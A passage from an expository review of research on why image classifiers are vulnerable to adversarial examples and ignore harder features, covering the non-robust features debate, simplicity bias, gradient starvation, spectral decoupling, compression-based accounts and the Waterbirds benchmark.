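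In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies by the original team. One concern was that the perturbations might contain traces of ordinary, robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label. But if each perturbation moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned class, it creates a small, consistent correlation that a network could learn to amplify.

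Goh (2019) measured the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on the random-label pictures using only those features, and tested it on the original photographs. It scored 23.5%, well above chance. Nonlinear features might leak more, so this is a lower bound on how much robust features contributed to the 63.3%.

After training on the shifted-label pictures, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance. In that dataset, the cat feature still has its full value of nearly +1 on pictures labelled with the wrong class, and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse it. A network that learned from robust features would therefore tend to give wrong answers on the test photographs. So the 43.7% is better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

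*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when the pictures have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to relabel the 50,000 training pictures, and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled pictures still reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothes, which a digit classifier had labelled as digits, classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are a case of distillation, in which a new network recovers an old one's features from its outputs.

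Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this description. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on that mistake could learn that green suggests "frog", which would help it recognise real frogs. In their view, this kind of distillation works only because the old network's features are useful.

The reply is reasonable, but the example involves a colour that anyone can see. Wallace's result therefore shows that success with wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of imperceptible features. The shifted-label experiment does provide that evidence, because each target label was set by a fixed rule before the image was perturbed. A cat picture was not labelled "ship" because of anything already in it, so what the network learned about real ships had to come from the small change to the pixels.

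### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. An ordinary attack adjusts the pixels to lower one network's loss for the target class. He added to this loss the average loss of ten other networks for the true class, so that the attack had to fool the first network while leaving the others correct. When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, the modified attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

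He then built a shifted-label dataset from these perturbations. A network trained on it gave the correct class for 2.5% of ordinary test photographs and the shifted class for 75.9%. It had evidently learned the rule people would see, that cats have one wrong label and dogs another. The new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations, although they had fooled the original one.

Nakkiran's other example contains just one feature worth learning. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the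 data. Fitting the wrong labels later made it fragile, although it had already learned the visible feature and had no other useful one to rely on.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed adversarial examples came only from useful features, or only from the dataset. They argued that removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, which supports the link between useful features and transfer.

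One can make a stronger argument for features than they did. The black and white pictures force a network to memorise many false labels, which is not typical of large, varied collections of photographs. As overfitting decreases, bugs should become rarer, and adversarial examples would persist because networks use different features from people. This argument is plausible for the artificial pictures, but Nakkiran's first experiment used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and a standard network, and his attack nearly always succeeded. Perturbations without useful features are evidently easy to find in ordinary photographs too, if one looks for them.

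The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to a third possible cause, interference between features that share a network's dimensions.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer agreed that networks rely on patterns people overlook, but regarded these as another example of shortcuts that fail when the data change, whether through an attacker's perturbation or fog. They cited networks that classify about half of ImageNet correctly from the finest detail alone, in pictures that look plain grey to people. Nobody used an adversarial attack to create these patterns, so they are independent evidence that people miss useful ones. Hendrycks and Gilmer also warned that adversarial training can make other problems worse, and cited a case where it lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are only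 a small part of what a network should withstand. In their experiments, "robust" means robust only to such changes, so a robust feature may still be quite unlike the features people use.

### The same patterns under other training objectives

If the faint patterns are real features of objects, we might expect them to help with tasks other than predicting labels. Li and colleagues tested this with three objectives that use no labels: matching altered copies of a picture (SimCLR), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to the frozen activations. They then divided each probe's accuracy by the accuracy for the same objective on the original photographs.

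The lowest of these ratios across all the objectives was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust dataset, even though ordinary training with labels worked well on the non-robust dataset. The reverse also held when Li and colleagues made faint patterns by attacking a SimCLR network. Another SimCLR network trained on these patterns reached 60.0% accuracy, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.7%, and one trained to fill in patches reached 10.1%, which is no better than guessing.

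Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. In one test, perturbations aimed at SimCLR's loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas perturbations aimed at the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. A simplified version of the SimCLR attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation between objectives is only partial.

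Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to an objective rather than "real" features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training pictures to trigger a particular answer. The comparison is inexact because a planted pattern doesn't help a network classify untouched photographs, while the patterns in the shifted-label set did.

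A faint pattern can predict the label and still contribute almost nothing to filling in a missing patch, so training on that task does little to make a network encode it. The low probe accuracies suggest that this happened. They are consistent with the claim that such features predict labels, but they count against treating them as basic properties of objects that any good vision system would pick up.

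### When visible and faint features conflict

The experiments so far show that networks can learn from faint patterns, but not how much they rely on these patterns when visible features are also available. Ilyas and colleagues address this in an appendix with a further test of the shifted-label dataset, where the perturbation and the picture's visible content both predict the training label. The visible content predicts it because every cat has the same wrong label.

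In an ordinary test photograph, the visible content and the faint patterns point to different labels, as shape and texture do in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Given a photograph of a cat, a network that relies on the visible content will give the shifted label, while one that relies on the faint patterns will answer "cat". The network gave the correct class for 43.7% of photographs and the shifted class for 16.2%, so it followed the faint patterns more often. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

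The preference depends on the attack, however. Before trying his modified attacks, Nakkiran ran the experiment with ordinary ones. With a limit of 8/255 per colour value, his network gave the correct class for 23.7% of photographs and the shifted class for 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible content. With a limit of 2.5 on the overall size of the perturbation, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so it relied more on the faint patterns. Neither result may describe ordinary training, because the attacks optimise each perturbation to produce the target class. This may make the faint patterns stronger and more consistent than in natural photographs, and so easier to learn.

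In a Reddit thread about the paper, one commenter argued that robust features must matter more than non-robust ones, because adding them to the random-label dataset would raise accuracy by about 30 points, while adding non-robust features to a robust dataset raised it by only 5 to 15. Andrew Ilyas replied that such comparisons depend on the size of the budget and that neither kind of feature was conclusively more important.

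### Why visible features fail to outweigh the faint ones

Useful non-robust features explain why a tiny perturbation can move a network's output, but not why the output moves far enough to change the classification. In an image of a dog, the perturbation barely changes the ears, muzzle and coat, so a network that gave those features enough weight would still classify the image as a dog.

Suppose a classifier answers "dog" when the weighted sum of one robust and one non-robust feature is positive. For a particular dog, both features equal 1. An attacker can lower the robust feature to 0.9 and the non-robust one to −2 within the budget. If both weights are 1, the score falls from 2 to −1.1 and the answer changes. If the robust feature has a weight of 3 instead, the score falls from 4 to 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 and the answer stays the same. Any weight above about 2.2 on the robust feature would be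 enough to prevent the change.

Adding two more visible features like the first would have the same effect as tripling its weight. A network that used the ears, muzzle and coat, each with a weight of 1, would also end at 0.7. On this account, adversarial examples need both a fragile feature that the network uses and visible features that it underuses. If the account is right about the visible features, the reasons networks leave them unused also help to explain why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

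But equal weights are not always a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes in which every coordinate of the input follows a bell curve. If the coordinates vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. For example, one coordinate might have a mean of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, while the other has means of +1/30 and −1/30, with a standard deviation of 1/30. A classifier using either coordinate alone would identify the animal correctly 84% of the time.

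The best weights are then 1 and 30, so that each coordinate adds 1 to the score of a typical dog. An attacker who can change both coordinates by 0.1 shifts their contributions by 0.1 and 3, as in the example above. The two coordinates together give 92.1% accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tripling the weight of the robust coordinate would protect a typical dog from this attack but lower that accuracy to 89.7%. In this model, adversarial training sets the weights as if every coordinate varied more than it does, which reduces the weight of the narrow coordinate most.

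Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a more extreme case, in which many weak features together outweigh a strong one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One robust feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

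With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right answer only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change moves the robust feature only from 1 to 0.94.

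A learner that knew all the probabilities would still be vulnerable. It would combine independent evidence correctly by adding up log-odds, the logarithm of how much more likely an observation is under one label than the other. For a typical example with y = +1, the robust feature contributes log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. Each weak feature contributes 2η times its value, an average of 0.0018, so 10,000 of them contribute 18. After the attack they contribute −18, and the total falls from about 21 to about −15. This learner gives the robust feature all the weight that the evidence justifies, and it is vulnerable because it also weights the weak features correctly.

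Nor would another method of combining the features avoid the problem. After the attack, an example whose robust feature is right looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose robust feature happens to be wrong. Such unaltered examples make up a share 1 − p of the data. If a classifier makes errors on a share δ of all unaltered examples, it can get at most δ/(1 − p) of this group wrong, and only by making those errors would it be right on the attacked examples that look the same. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most

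p × δ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 this limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy classifies at most 19% of attacked examples correctly. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution.

Some evidence suggests that real pictures resemble this construction. On handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignores them. Goh found no single linear feature for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 that was both useful and non-robust, but combining many weak, fragile features produced one.

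The construction assumes that the visible feature is wrong 5% of the time and that no other visible feature can correct those errors. If visible features together identified nearly every object, p would approach 1 and the limit would disappear. A commenter in the Reddit thread cites 94% accuracy for one person who labelled part of the CIFAR-10 test set. With p = 0.94 and the ordinary network's accuracy of 95.3%, the formula gives a rough upper limit of 74% accuracy under attack. The network actually scored 0% under attacks of size 0.5. Real photographs don't follow the construction exactly, but the gap suggests that a trade-off in the data explains only part of the vulnerability. Underused visible features and bugs could both explain some of the rest.

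Even where a fully robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that for some artificial tasks, a robust classifier is easy to identify from the available data in principle, but no algorithm in a broad class can compute it efficiently. Ilyas and colleagues give a simpler example, a dataset on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training produces the robust one. Because the classifier can represent the robust solution, its fragility in this example comes from the training objective, not a lack of capacity.

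For real photographs, the cause is harder to identify. In the Reddit thread, andrew_ilyas suggested that networks' architecture or capacity might prevent them from expressing some of the features people use, and that adversarial training might also need more data. Another commenter thought that current architectures probably could represent a robust classifier, and that the difficulty was in training them.

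## Images with an easy half and a hard half

Nobody can list all the features that predict the label of an ordinary photograph, so it is hard to tell which ones a network has left unused, or whether it could have learned them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by building datasets from a few features whose difficulty they could control.

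Each image in one of these datasets, MNIST-CIFAR, has a handwritten digit from MNIST in one half and a photograph from CIFAR-10 in the other. In one class the digit is always a zero and the photograph always shows a car. In the other class the digit is always a one and the photograph always shows a truck. People can see both halves and could work out the label from either, but a zero is much easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck.

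### Shuffling one half at a time

To find out which half a network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with the digit from another randomly chosen test image. The digit then carries no information about the label, so a network that relies only on the digit will drop to 50% accuracy, and a network that ignores it will do as well as before. They then shuffled the photographs in the same way, and also compared the logits before and after shuffling.

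Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 joined images and scored how well the logits separated the two classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. All four scored 1.00. Shuffling the photographs, so that half came from the wrong class, left the scores at 1.00 and hardly changed the logits. Shuffling the digits instead lowered the scores to between 0.50 and 0.54, both on this dataset and on two further versions with other digits or objects. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the cars and trucks alone.

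The labels "easy" and "hard" are only intuitive for digits and vehicles, so the same study also used artificial data with an exact measure of difficulty. Each example is a list of 50 numbers. A "linear" number lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates them. For a "slab" number, the two classes occupy alternating bands along the line. With three bands, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. Separating k bands requires a function with at least k − 1 straight pieces, and Shah and colleagues define the simplest feature as the one that needs the fewest pieces.

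Each example in one dataset had one linear number and 49 five-band numbers, and each example in another had one five-band number and 49 seven-band numbers. Any one of these numbers was enough to determine the label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simplest number alone. Shuffling the other 49 together had no effect on how well the logits separated the classes. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear number when there were 249 five-band numbers beside it.

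The preference persisted even when the simplest feature was the least predictive. In a third dataset, the linear number was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy. Each of the 49 seven-band numbers allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks and kept the best combination for each. These networks scored 94% to 95% on test data, and fell to 50% when the linear number was shuffled. On the training data they scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples that they could not classify from the linear number, although they could have classified them correctly from any one of the seven-band numbers.

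### Room for both features

The networks were large enough to learn the hard feature. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear number, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

Networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR are unlikely to lack room for both features, because telling a zero from a one takes very little capacity, and a network that can tell cars from trucks should have that much to spare. For the slab data, Shah and colleagues describe a solution that uses every number in the input by building a small classifier for each one and averaging their outputs. The average is perfectly accurate, and an attacker has to change many numbers to reverse it. Large networks can represent this solution, but training does not produce it. Capacity did matter in one respect, since the smallest network in the noisy experiment lacked the room to memorise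 all the noisy examples.

The networks continued to use only the simplest feature when Shah and colleagues changed the training procedure. They tried four activation functions, three versions of gradient descent, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a penalty on large weights. They also made the random starting weights ten times larger or smaller.

Ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks, helped only when the available features were equally simple. When the data contained only five-band numbers and there were too few examples to learn them well, single networks reached about 75% accuracy. An ensemble of ten scored about 20 points higher because its members had learned different numbers. When the data included a noisy linear number, every member used it and made the same mistakes, so the ensemble stayed at 75%.

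Adversarial training seems a more promising remedy, because a network that used every feature would be harder to fool. Shah and colleagues tested it on data with ten five-band numbers and ten seven-band numbers. A classifier that uses only the five-band numbers can withstand perturbations of at most 0.30, while one that uses all twenty can withstand about 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to resist perturbations of up to 0.25 using only the five-band numbers. Training against perturbations of 0.3 or more failed completely, and accuracy stayed at 50%. Widening the layers to 2,000 units did not help. According to Shah and colleagues, networks with only 200 units per layer can represent the most robust classifier, so the failure is an example of optimisation difficulty.

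On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the photographs. (The published table gives accuracies near 50% for shuffled photographs, which would mean that the networks relied on them. The text describes the opposite, so the column probably refers to shuffled digits.) The photographs may have been too unreliable to use under this attack, which could change each pixel value by 0.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is about ten times the 8/255 that Nakkiran allowed on CIFAR-10, and it may be enough to hide the difference between a car and a truck.

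The same result complicates the link between unused features and adversarial examples. The adversarially trained networks became robust without using the photographs, so the ordinary networks' vulnerability must have come at least partly from how they processed the digits. Still, an attacker can leave unchanged any feature that the network ignores. Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fooled one of the ordinary networks on many images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit. The harm from ignoring features is clearer in the slab data, where using the ignored numbers would have doubled the perturbation that a classifier could withstand.

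### How one feature starves another

Gradient starvation can explain why a network that could learn both features learns only one. The effect follows from the logistic loss, and a small example shows how strong it can be.

Suppose that feature j has the same strength s_j in every example and always points towards the correct label. If the network gives it a weight w_j, the margin, which is the logit multiplied by the label, is

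m = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂,

and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Gradient descent increases each weight at the rate

e × s_j, where e = 1 / (1 + exp(m)).

The remaining error e is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer, about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Every feature's gradient has e as a factor, so a large margin from one feature slows learning for all of them.

This alone would not leave the weaker feature unused. With strengths of 5 and 1 and weights that start at zero, the weights always have a ratio of 5 to 1, and the weaker feature supplies 1/26 of the margin. A second layer makes the imbalance much larger. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, each feature passes through two weights of its own, a_j and b_j, so that w_j = a_j × b_j. The gradient for each of the two is proportional to the other. If both start at the same small positive value, they stay equal, and w_j grows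 at the rate

2 × e × s_j × w_j.

Each feature now grows in proportion to its current size, like money earning compound interest, and the stronger feature has the higher interest rate. The solution is

w_j(t) = w_j(0) × exp(2 × s_j × E(t)),

where E(t) is the error accumulated since the start of training. Both features share the same E(t), so it cancels when we compare them:

growth of feature 2 = (growth of feature 1)^(s₂/s₁).

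With strengths of 5 and 1, when the stronger feature has grown 1,000-fold, the weaker has grown by a factor of 1,000^(1/5), or about 4. If both effective weights w_j started at 0.001, they are now 1 and 0.004. The margin is 5, almost all of it from the stronger feature, and the remaining error has fallen to 0.0067. For the weaker feature to grow 1,000-fold, the stronger would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the error would be practically zero long before that.

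Without the stronger feature, the weaker one would still reach a margin of 5, but it would need about six times as much accumulated error. The example therefore reproduces the main finding of Shah and colleagues, that a network can learn a feature alone and still ignore it when an easier one is present.

Slab features are also at a disadvantage at the start of training. With three bands, the numbers in the outer bands are positive as often as negative, so they average zero, as do those in the middle band, and no single weighted sum of them gives a consistent signal about the label. Shah and colleagues prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear number, one three-band number and many numbers of pure noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the three-band number are still close to their starting values, while those on the linear number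 are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Their proof uses the hinge loss, which has no gradient for an example whose margin exceeds a fixed value.

If growth compounds, a feature that starts with a larger weight should have an advantage. Shah and colleagues tested something similar by training networks on seven-band numbers alone, then replacing one of the unused numbers with a linear one and continuing the training. The networks learned to use the linear number and relied less, though still partly, on the seven-band numbers. When the starting weights were an even mix of trained and random values, or closer to random, the networks ended up using only the linear number.

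Starvation does not fully explain the experiment with the noisy linear number. The linear number could not classify about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, so many of these still had a large error after the networks had learned it. The networks could have used the gradient from these examples to learn the slabs, but they used it mostly to memorise the examples. There may have been too few examples for gradient descent to find a seven-band pattern before it had memorised them. If so, the easy feature harms the hard one by leaving fewer examples from which to learn it, even when some gradient remains.

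### Penalising large logits

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this effect in *Gradient Starvation*, starting from two moons, a standard test dataset of points that form two interlocking crescents on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The points were then shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, by a margin of only 0.1. The same network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, so its boundary passed very close to many of the points. Longer training, weight penalties, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

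The theorem covers networks so wide that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights throughout training, a condition called the neural tangent kernel regime. It concerns two classes and two features that overlap slightly in the examples they affect. When one feature is stronger than the other, increasing its strength reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. A "feature" here is a direction in the space of the network's weights, and it need not match anything a person could see.

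The one-layer example above shows why. Suppose training also penalises large weights by adding λ/2 times the sum of their squares to the loss. At the optimum, each weight then equals e × s_j / λ. Strengthening the first feature raises the margin and lowers the error e, so the second weight shrinks even though the second feature is unchanged. This form of starvation does not depend on compounding growth, and longer training does not remove it.

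Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises the squared logits in place of the squared weights:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2) × m².

The gradient for each feature now contains the factor e − λm instead of e. With λ = 0.01, this factor reaches zero at a margin of about 3.4 and is negative beyond it, so training makes very confident answers less confident. In the theory, the change makes the remaining error on each example independent of the errors on the others.

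The penalty would not help in the example with fixed strengths, because the gradients for both features would reach zero at the same margin. It can help when the easy feature is stronger in some examples than in others. A network that relies on that feature alone then gives some examples too large a margin and others too small a margin, and it can reduce the loss by using a second feature to even them out. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) notes that the method needs data in which no single simple feature is perfectly predictive. The two-moons result suggests that a slightly weaker condition is enough, because the penalty restored the curved boundary there even though the horizontal coordinate separated the classes perfectly, by a narrow margin that varied from point to point.

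The table compares networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and with the penalty.

| Task | Test data | Ordinary loss | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Under attack | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unaltered | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Under attack | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits | Colours reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour | All faces | 94.6% | 91.6% |
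| Hair colour | Worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

The gains under attack suggest that ordinary training left useful information in the photographs unused. However, the attack relies on the gradient of the network's loss, and a penalty on the logits changes that gradient. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the attack becoming less effective, which stronger attacks would reveal.

The coloured digits show more directly which features the networks use. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network that prefers colour is therefore using the feature that is both easier and more predictive in training. When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digits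 and left only the reversed colours, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary network was almost certain of these answers, while the penalised one was much less so. With the digits restored, shape could outweigh colour only in the penalised network. Every method compared had its settings tuned on the test images, so the penalised network's 68.4% accuracy is probably higher than one could expect with an unknown shortcut.

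In the hair-colour task, a ResNet-50 had to label faces as blond or dark-haired. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, and the ordinary network recognised few of them, apparently because it used sex as a cue for hair colour. The penalty more than doubled accuracy for this group but lowered overall accuracy by three points. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune, two for each class. In both tasks, the architecture was the same with and without the penalty, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain the ordinary networks' failures.

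### What the theorems assume

The theorem by Morwani and colleagues gives conditions under which an infinitely wide network ends up depending on a single coordinate with a straight class boundary. It is more general than the theorem by Shah and colleagues because the other features can have almost any shape, but it still requires the features to be independent of one another within each class. This condition fails in photographs, where a dog's ears, coat and muzzle all vary with its breed. The straight-boundary coordinate must also separate the classes by a wide enough margin. No other coordinate may have a straight boundary, so the theorem does not cover a choice between several equally simple features.

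The proof suggests a reason for disuse other than starvation. When training of such a network converges, it finds the classifier with the largest possible margin for a fixed total size of weights. A straight boundary gives more margin per unit of weight than a bent one, so the margin is largest when all the weight is on the easy coordinate. The solution that gradient descent approaches therefore doesn't use the hard feature. This margin is the size of the network's output, not the distance an attacker has to move the input, so a network can maximise it and still have a boundary very close to the data, as in the two-moons example.

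Morwani and colleagues also prove a version for networks whose weights hardly move during training, but only for one very specific dataset.

To look for the same behaviour on real photographs, they froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained a small network with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 outputs. They then searched this 2,048-dimensional space for a few directions that determined the small network's answers. As in the MNIST-CIFAR test, they combined one picture's values along these directions with another picture's values along all the other directions. The third and fourth columns show the percentage of answers that were right for the first picture.

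| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy on real pictures | Accuracy on mixed pictures | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 34% |
| The same photographs in two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 29% |
| Water birds and land birds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 25% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 39% |

A few directions determine most of the answers, but a direction in this space is not a visible feature. Any linear classifier with two classes depends on exactly one direction, which could combine ears, coat and background. More relevantly, new networks trained on the remaining directions were also accurate, so the first network had left predictive information unused.

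The last column also suggests that networks do not always ignore harder features completely. Replacing everything outside the chosen directions changed the logits by 25% to 39%, though the label usually stayed the same. Shuffling the photographs in the original MNIST-CIFAR experiment caused no comparable change. Networks may therefore ignore harder features completely only when the data are as clear-cut as the artificial data, where an easy feature always gives the right answer.

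### How more data changes the preference

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice of feature as a problem in data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N pictures that they already have. One can first send a rule for predicting the labels, then the extra information needed to correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

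cost of the rule + N × extra bits per picture.

A network that behaves like an ideal compressor uses the rule with the lowest total of bits, counting those needed to describe the rule and those it wastes across the N pictures in the dataset. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per picture, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per picture. The colour rule has the lower total until N passes 1,800/0.4 = 4,500, after which the shape rule does.

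The description length of a rule is hard to measure directly, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from learning speed. They train networks on datasets of increasing size in which only one feature predicts the label, then add up the extra prediction error the networks make before they have fully learned that feature. A feature that a network can learn from a few examples has a short description by this measure.

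Experiments tested the theory on images of digits with three features: the shape, a colour, and a pattern of dots in the last column of pixels. The dot pattern showed which part of the dataset an image belonged to, and the number of possible patterns could be varied. In one series of experiments, networks used colour when they had little data and shape when they had more. In another, they started with shape and changed to the dot patterns. Larger sets of patterns took longer to learn and delayed the change from shape to dots, as the theory predicts. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976. The theory treats each change as sudden, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

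So more data favours the more predictive feature, whether or not people would use it. With enough data, the networks relied on dots at the edge of the picture to identify digits, which no person would do.

On MNIST-CIFAR, the theory implies that training on more images of the same kind would never make a network use the photographs. The rule for the digit is shorter and at least as predictive, so a longer rule that used the photograph would save no bits on the labels. On the noisy slab data, the linear number is uninformative for 10% of examples. Relying on it wastes one bit on each of these, or about 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. If a rule for the seven-band number takes over 4,000 bits more to describe, the theory implies that a network should ignore that number at this dataset size, but begin to use it once the dataset is large enough. Repeating the experiment with more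 examples would test the theory well, because Shah and colleagues found no training setting that produced this change.

The theory cannot show whether capacity or optimisation difficulty makes a feature complex. Marty and colleagues measure complexity by training networks, so anything that makes a feature slow to learn makes it count as complex. They also compare rules that use entirely separate features, whereas a network trained on photographs can combine many partly predictive ones.

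### Removing the easy directions

If a network doesn't use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR only because the digits are easier, it should learn the photographs once it can no longer use the digits. Shah and colleagues removed the easy feature from the data and showed that this happens. Yunis produced a similar change without altering the images or specifying which half was easy.

Yunis trained a simple network with four layers of weights to convergence, then applied singular value decomposition to each layer's weight matrix. This splits the matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input, and ranks them by size. He recorded the three leading directions in each layer and trained a new network from scratch, removing any component of the weights and gradients along those directions at every step. He repeated this, adding three more directions to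 the list after each round. Morwani and colleagues had earlier used a similar procedure that removes directions from the input alone.

The test exchanged the digits between the two classes while keeping the labels the same. In the early rounds this caused errors on almost 100% of images, and exchanging the photographs instead had no effect, so the networks relied entirely on the digit. In later rounds, exchanging the photographs caused errors on over 70% of images, while exchanging the digits added few errors to those the network already made. Errors on normal test images also increased, as expected when a network has to classify by the harder half.

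The first-layer weights show how this happened. In the first round, the two leading directions were detectors for the digits zero and one. Later networks used finer and finer details of the pen strokes. The networks started using the photographs only after these details were gone too. The method therefore forced them from one half to the other, but did not teach a single network to weigh both equally.

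This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the reason the network ignored the photographs. Each round reduced the network's capacity by leaving it fewer directions to work with, yet it began to use a feature that it had ignored when its capacity was greater.

The networks may have encoded something about the vehicles all along. Yunis trained linear probes to tell cars from trucks using the combined middle layers of five networks. The probes reached 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis cautions that the probe was almost as large as the original network, so it may have learned part of the task itself. The difference in accuracy between early and late networks is small compared with the change in which features they used, so it is unclear how much a new last layer could have achieved without retraining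 the rest.

Whether the constraint works depends on how it is applied. When Yunis treated all the weights of a layer as one long list of numbers and removed directions from the space of such lists, the networks never learned the photographs, because a network can easily avoid a few directions in so large a space without changing what it computes. Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to the smaller directions in each update, did not help either. The successful version has so far worked only for this small network and dataset. With larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs, it gave no clear gain over an ordinary ensemble, and Yunis suspects that the networks relearned the same features along different directions.

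## Features that are encoded but not used

If a network encodes a feature but ignores it, training a new last layer should be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* on several datasets, of which Waterbirds is the best known.

### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a landscape from another, and the task is to label the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training images in each group:

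| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images in each class. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background, so the background carries no information about the label. The usual metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird class and background. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

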